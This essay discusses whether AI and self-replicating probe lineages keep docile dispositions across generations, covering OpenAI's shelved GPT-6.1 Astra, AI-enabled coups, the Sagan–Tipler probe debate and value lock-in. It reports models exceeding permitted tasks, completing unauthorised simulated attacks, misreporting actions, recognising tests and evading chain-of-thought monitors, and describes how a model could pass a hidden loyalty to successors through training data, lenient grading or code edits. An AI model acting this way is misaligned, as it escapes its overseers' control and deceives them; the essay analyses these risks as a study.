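In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because it was less docile than its predecessor. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

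The model had improved in another respect, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. This looks like the negative genetic correlation that worries breeders. An agent that pushes through obstacles finishes more tasks, but those obstacles include missing permissions. A single pair of models can't establish the correlation, but it is better evidence than chess programs provide, because these agents have some room to disobey.

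The problem had been growing before GPT-6.1. The UK's AI Security Institute tested several OpenAI models in simulated security exercises and measured how often they completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers. The rate was zero for GPT-5.5, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

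The institute used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5 and ran these evaluations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. It also noted that the models may have behaved differently because they had identified the exercise as a simulation. The rates are also not enough to tell whether each model inherited the fault from the one before, because an older model may have been just as likely to try to attack the suppliers but not skilled enough to finish. To separate the tendency to attack from the skill to succeed, testers would have to count attempts as well as completed attacks.

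OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

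The sequence resembles a lapse followed by a correction. OpenAI noticed that one generation was worse, held it back, and produced another about as docile as the model before the lapse. This is encouraging, but one successful correction in one attempt is compatible with any value of c above about 5 per cent. People at OpenAI, rather than a model, decided that GPT-6.1 had failed, so the case is evidence for human oversight with automated help and not for a chain in which each model judges the next.

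Other findings in the same report suggest that correction may become harder. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become less reliable with each generation, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. He may be too pessimistic about the present, since monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But Clymer's hope of detecting an agent's plan to defect depends largely on such methods.

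### Hidden loyalties

An AI system that supervises its successor's training can pass on the wrong disposition as well as a docile one. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, describes how this could happen. Someone with access to a model's training, such as an executive or an intruder, could make it secretly loyal to him while it behaved normally in tests. Once AI systems did much of the work of building other AI systems, the model could give its successors the same loyalty without his tampering with the training again. Later generations might then hold powerful positions, for example in an army, before anyone discovered the loyalty.

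A model that helps to build its successor can pass on its own dispositions by writing examples for the training data, grading answers slightly too generously when they suit its aim, altering the training code, or approving a successor that it should have rejected. It may also transmit them without trying, because traits can pass through data that look harmless, an effect called subliminal learning.

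Even a model that acquired an aim by accident, with no human responsible, would have the same reason to pass it on, because, as Christiano's argument assumes, agents generally prefer successors that share their preferences. Hidden aims may therefore have a basin of attraction too. A docile lineage needs overseers who notice faults, but a lineage with a hidden aim has a member in each generation working to preserve it, as long as that member is competent enough to avoid being noticed.

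Auditors can stop a hidden loyalty from being passed on if they get enough independent chances to find it. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in each generation, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten generations, and if they have a 50 per cent chance, that falls to 0.1 per cent. But these figures assume that the auditors are trying to find it. If the auditors are models from the same lineage, they may have inherited the loyalty, and ten audits could be no more likely to expose it than one.

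The Backdoor Code game gives a little evidence about how hard hidden loyalties might be to find. Even the best Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50 per cent against the weakest Guards, which suggests that hidden flaws in short programs are often easy to spot. But GPT-4o wrote one backdoor that only three Guards noticed, and Engels and colleagues point out that real attacks can be spread over many files. Reading code also would not reveal a loyalty stored in a model's weights.

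Developers could use checkers from outside the lineage, such as another company's model, human auditors, or an old model stored before the suspect generation existed. Clymer's varied population would serve the same purpose if its members really had different origins. The old model is probably the easiest to trust, but it falls further behind with every generation. Every 400 Elo points that the Houdini gains on a checker cuts the checker's odds of winning by a factor of ten.

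## How long a disposition could last over centuries or longer

An outside checker helps only while it can reach the lineage. Probes that copied themselves from star to star would be out of reach for most of their lineage's history, which could last millions of years. Scientists have argued about such probes since 1980, when the physicist Frank Tipler published "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". The debate is mainly about whether humanity is alone in the Galaxy, but it depends partly on whether a civilisation could trust its machines' distant descendants.

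### Whether anyone would launch them

Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out von Neumann probes?* quotes Tipler's description of a probe that copies itself at one star and sends the copies to the nearest other stars. The copies do the same until probes have reached every star in the Galaxy. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates that this would take 4 million to 300 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so a single launch long ago should have brought probes here. Nobody has found any, and Tipler concluded that no other civilisation exists.

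Tipler conceded that copying errors could make the probes dangerous. But according to Wiley, he argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, so they could build in restrictions that make any mutated probe a "still-birth". Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never take the risk. A mutated probe might destroy its makers, or escape every limit on its reproduction and turn the whole Galaxy into more probes. They took the absence of probes as a sign that other civilisations are cautious. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out that they assumed much faster replication than Tipler had. Slower replication would delay the damage but wouldn't make the probes more trustworthy.

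Readers of *Physics Today* had already raised similar doubts in letters collected under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. The astronomer Frank Drake complained that Tipler treated whatever is possible as inevitable. Jonathan Katz thought that anything resembling a modern computer would break down on the way. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj expected the code that probes use to recognise one another to fail sooner or later, and probes would then consume other probes for their materials. They argued that an infallible system would need infinite energy. They may be right, but the makers don't need an infallible system, because error-correcting codes can make failures extremely rare with a modest amount of extra memory.

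Tipler (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, sorted his critics' objections into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens. Sagan and Newman's explanation for the missing probes relies on both kinds, because it assumes that control of probes is unreliable and that every civilisation is cautious. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts the second assumption. Civilisations are rarely united, and once the technology is good enough, a handful of people could launch a probe despite a ban. This weakens Sagan and Newman's explanation but makes their fear of losing control of probes more pressing, since people who ignore a ban may also be careless about safeguards.

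Wiley compares self-replicating probes to human cells to argue that the risk of a probe turning cancerous is low. Filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one per star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Even without better engineering, he reckons, the risk of a cancerous probe should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. If two people in five get cancer, that is about 4 in a million.

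The comparison assumes that a probe copies itself as reliably as a cell divides, which is the point in dispute. A tumour also dies with its host, whereas a cancerous probe could keep spreading. Cancer is only one way to lose control, since a probe could reproduce at exactly the planned rate and still ignore every message from home.

Wiley adds that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a person and would recognise a dangerously abnormal offspring. He proposes dismissing the cancer scenario unless we can imagine it happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy. Such humans probably wouldn't turn the Galaxy into copies of themselves. But few people would expect their descendants to still take orders from Earth after 10,000 years, so probes could easily pass Wiley's test without remaining docile.

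### How many generations the Galaxy needs

If the number of probes triples each generation, one probe could produce 100 billion machines in 24 generations. But a lineage would need 20,000 generations to cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light years if stars are 5 light years apart and each generation travels only to the next star. A disposition that survives each generation with probability 0.999, and never returns once lost, has about two chances in a billion of surviving all 20,000.

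The instruction tape could do much better. The error correction that Ellery and Eiben want would allow one faulty copy in a million for a billion-bit tape. At that rate, the last tape in the chain has a 98 per cent chance of matching the founder's. The whole mission would produce about 100,000 new copying errors, and a 32-bit checksum would very probably catch all of them. These figures support Tipler on the copying of instructions.

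The tape must also survive flights between stars. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* notes that Matloff, another participant in the debate, considers the stability of computer memory on such flights unresolved. A probe could reduce the damage by correcting its memory daily instead of once per generation, if the correcting circuits also last for centuries.

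The same paper responds to Sagan's fear of runaway replication with Ellery's cap on the number of generations. A cap of thirteen generations would keep the probes within 65 light years of home. A cap of 20,000 would let them cross the Galaxy, but also let a faulty line of probes multiply for thousands of generations.

### Lineages that wear out

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, studies errors that checksums cannot catch. Machines cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, so a slightly inaccurate machine, such as a badly made robot arm, builds a slightly worse one. The lineage can decay "without a single bit being changed" in its computers.

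Biologists had worried that mistakes could accumulate in the same way in cells, because ribosomes build proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. In mathematical models from the 1970s, the error rate settles at a stable level if ribosomes are accurate enough. Below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above this threshold.

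Kowald's model of the probes covers only the collapse. A probe's level of function after n generations is

S(n) = qⁿ

where q is the share of function that each generation passes on. The time it takes to build the next probe is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the level at which building stops and k sets the overall speed. Kowald chose a loss of 5 per cent per generation (q = 0.95), a breakdown level of 10 per cent, and an initial building time of 500 years. The probes travel at one hundredth of the speed of light between stars 5 light years apart. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, and they never get beyond 225 light years because the lineage breaks down after 45 generations.

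Kowald calls this a toy model, and the 5 per cent is illustrative rather than measured. The result depends heavily on that figure. The table uses his formula and breakdown level with smaller losses.

| Loss of function per generation | Generations before breakdown | Greatest distance in light years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 |
| 1% | 229 | about 1,150 |
| 0.1% | 2,301 | about 11,500 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | about 115,000 |

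Probes that lost one part in 10,000 could therefore cross the Galaxy. With enough error correction, as in cells, they would not wear out. They would need manufacturing standards that don't come from the parent machine, such as a length defined by the wavelength of a particular kind of light, which is the same at every star.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build such a probe but thinks they would have no reason to. Quality checks take time and equipment, and people want results while they are alive. He guesses that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most, even without ageing, while probes would need about 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. He concludes that every civilisation would choose fast, slightly inaccurate probes that eventually fail. This is plausible for most civilisations, but his argument requires it to be true of all of them. It also assumes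 that the makers are biological, and a civilisation of machines might be much more patient.

The decay would eventually limit the probes' spread, which a civilisation afraid of them might welcome, but it may destroy docility before it stops reproduction. Suppose the receiver for orders from home stops working when a probe's function falls below 50 per cent. At Kowald's rate, this happens in the 14th generation, but the probes can still reproduce until the 44th, which leaves 31 generations that multiply and cannot receive a stop signal.

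### Probes that eat probes

The Nadjs' idea of cannibal probes came back in 2005, when Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutated predators might explain why we see no probes. Forgan tested this with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. If R is the number of prey probes at a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands, then

dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R RP

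dP/dt = b_P RP − d_P P

The prey probes multiply at a rate b_R until they approach K, the largest number a star's resources can support, and they die when they meet predator probes. The predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die off at a rate d_P. Forgan applied the equations to a network of 500 stars, with both kinds of probe travelling between neighbouring stars.

In Forgan's basic case, K is 20, b_R is 0.6, d_R is 1.33, and b_P and d_P are both 1. If we ignore the small flow between stars, the populations settle at R = d_P / b_P = 1 and P = (b_R / d_R)(1 − R/K), or about 0.43. Each star then has about 1,000 prey and 430 predators, compared with 20,000 prey if there were no predators. When Forgan let growth rates vary from star to star, the populations kept rising and falling, with a main period of nearly nine million years. Large numbers of prey survived in every version, so he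 rejected predation as an explanation for the missing probes. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticizes some of his assumptions but agrees with his conclusion.

Wiley had reached a similar view without equations. Predators on Earth can catch their prey because prey animals stop to eat and sleep. Probes spread outwards from their home star as fast as they can, so a predator that appears later could thin out the probes behind the frontier but would rarely catch those at the frontier.

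In the basic case nearly a third of the machines are predators and they never die out, which is bad for anyone hoping to keep control. Faster reproduction by the docile probes wouldn't help, because the equilibrium number of prey doesn't depend on their reproduction rate, b_R. Doubling b_R would only double the number of predators. The NASA team's idea of using predator machines against a runaway population would also be only partly effective under these equations, because with the runaway machines as prey, predators remove about 95 per cent of them and the rest persist.

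Forgan's model starts with both kinds of probe at the first star, so it describes what happens after a mutation and doesn't estimate how likely the mutation is. If error correction works as well as the tape calculation suggests, random errors might never produce a predator, but a probe that can rewrite its own instructions might still become one.

Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that the debate between Sagan and Tipler had no clear winner, and Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports that Tipler's paper still provokes argument. The absence of alien probes cannot settle whether control over them would last, because we would see none if nobody had built any, if they had all worn out, or if they were following instructions to stay quiet.

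### Keeping a goal for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are much more optimistic about what engineers could preserve, though not about whether engineers should preserve it. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever work people can do, would make it feasible to store a detailed set of goals without loss and to build an institution that pursued those goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. In *What is lock-in?*, Riedel defines values as locked in when a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level of the world order and its values don't change.

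The argument starts with the claim that stored goals could last a very long time if lost copies are replaced. Suppose ten archives each hold a copy of the goals, and each has a 1 per cent chance of destruction per century. If nobody replaces lost copies, all ten will almost certainly be gone within 100,000 years. But if the surviving archives replace lost copies every century, the goals disappear only if all ten archives fail in the same century. The probability of that is 10⁻²⁰ per century, or 10⁻¹⁶ over a million years.

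A shared cause of failure changes this. If a war or a faulty repair program has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all ten archives in any century, the risk is about 1 per cent over a million years, and destruction is practically certain over a trillion. For the archives to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, the total risk would have to be below one in a trillion per century, which is too small for anyone to test.

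The AI systems that carry out the goals must not drift either. People die and their successors have different values, but an institution can keep the original AI system and compare later versions with it. Checking each machine only against its parent allows many small, acceptable differences to add up. If random errors shift a disposition by σ in each generation, the typical shift after 10,000 generations is 100σ. If the institution restores the original every 100 generations, the typical shift never exceeds 10σ.

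Comparing a system with its original is easy if the system should never change, because any difference is a fault, but a system that learns will always differ, so the checker has to decide which differences matter. The institution could avoid that judgment by starting again from the stored version, much as Roe and colleagues stopped traits from growing by restarting each language model from the original. It would then lose what the system had learned, unless it found a way to pass on the knowledge without the changed disposition.

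The last requirement is power. An institution without serious rivals could suppress threats from within and stop others from leaving to settle empty parts of space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see three main limits on such an institution:

- alien civilisations, which might already be more powerful at first contact
- the eventual exhaustion of usable energy
- a physical event that affects the whole universe, although standard cosmology predicts none

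They don't claim that people would choose to build this institution, and they accept that almost nobody might want one whose goal its makers could not later change. But they also think extreme stability might arise by default, without much deliberate effort, if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying, developers could cheaply and stably give AI any goal, and AI systems were equally effective whatever their final goals.

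The last two conditions are the doubtful ones. Developers cannot yet reliably keep a model within its permitted tasks from one release to the next, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. If all goals were equally effective, docile systems would have as many successors as others, which Hendrycks denies. A dominant institution could address this problem by deciding which systems have successors, but it would itself have to be docile or well-intentioned, and nobody would be in a position to correct it.

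*What is lock-in?* also defines lock-in more broadly, so that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Docility could meet this definition in a population of probes with no central authority. The probes would have to compare themselves with their neighbours, which is slow. A probe five light years away could detect a changed neighbour five years after the change, but at Kowald's speeds it would need another 500 years to reach it and intervene.

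### The same words in new circumstances

Kowald's argument and the lock-in argument don't really contradict each other, because Kowald is concerned with worn machinery, while Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start from stored information. Good engineering might both maintain the machinery and preserve the information. A lineage could still lose its original disposition if its machines began to apply the same stored instructions differently.

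Suppose the probes carry a rule to obey any order from a human. After 10,000 years a message arrives from the makers' descendants, who have copied their minds into computers. The rule doesn't specify whether these descendants count as human. One group of probes might obey and another, 5 light years away, might refuse, even though checksums confirm that their tapes are identical.

This problem has arisen in human law within a few centuries. The United States Constitution has prohibited "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, but the Supreme Court did not rule until 2005 that this forbids executing people for crimes committed before age 18. Some people think the ruling departed from what the text meant, while others think it reflects a better understanding of that meaning. Comparing the current text with the original can't resolve the disagreement.

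A defender of the lock-in argument could reply that the institution should store the interpreter as well as the text. The institution would then put each new question to a fresh copy of the founding AI system. This would help considerably, because every ruling would start from the same point instead of building on earlier rulings. It could also give each new generation a fixed set of old cases and check that its answers had not changed.

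But someone has to describe the new case to the founding system, and the description can determine the answer. A system that has encountered only biological humans may decide differently depending on whether the case is described as "people who moved into computers" or "programs that imitate people". Its answer will be repeatable, but it may not be the one its makers would have wanted.

The choice of probe also affects how long a disposition lasts. Kowald describes probes that never change their minds or question their mission, while Wiley wants probes more intelligent than people. A simple probe has little ability to reinterpret its orders, but it will handle unforeseen situations badly. An intelligent one will handle them better, but it could also conclude in good faith that its orders no longer require it to obey Earth.

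### Preserving a mistake

Methods for preserving instructions work equally well on bad ones. Suppose the founders define a human by features of human DNA, and their descendants later alter those features. Ten archives, a checksum and regular comparison with the original would all preserve the faulty definition, and a system that corrected it would appear to have drifted from its instructions.

Permanent docility is safer than a permanent goal in one respect, because the makers can replace a bad instruction once they discover it. But they can't easily fix a mistake in the part that determines whose corrections the machine accepts.

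Radio signals travel much faster than probes, so distance doesn't stop a correction from reaching them. With Kowald's figures and no wear, the frontier advances 5 light years every 1,000 years, including the time spent building. After 45,000 years it is 225 light years away, and a correction sent from home would catch up with it in about 226 years. Control therefore depends on working receivers and on someone at home who still has the authority to send orders.

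That authority could change hands. If the probes obey any message signed with a secret key, they will obey a thief or a tyrant who obtains it. The makers could divide the authority among five keyholders and require any three of them to agree. That would make the authority much harder to steal, but if three of the keys were lost over the following millennia, nobody could correct the probes again.
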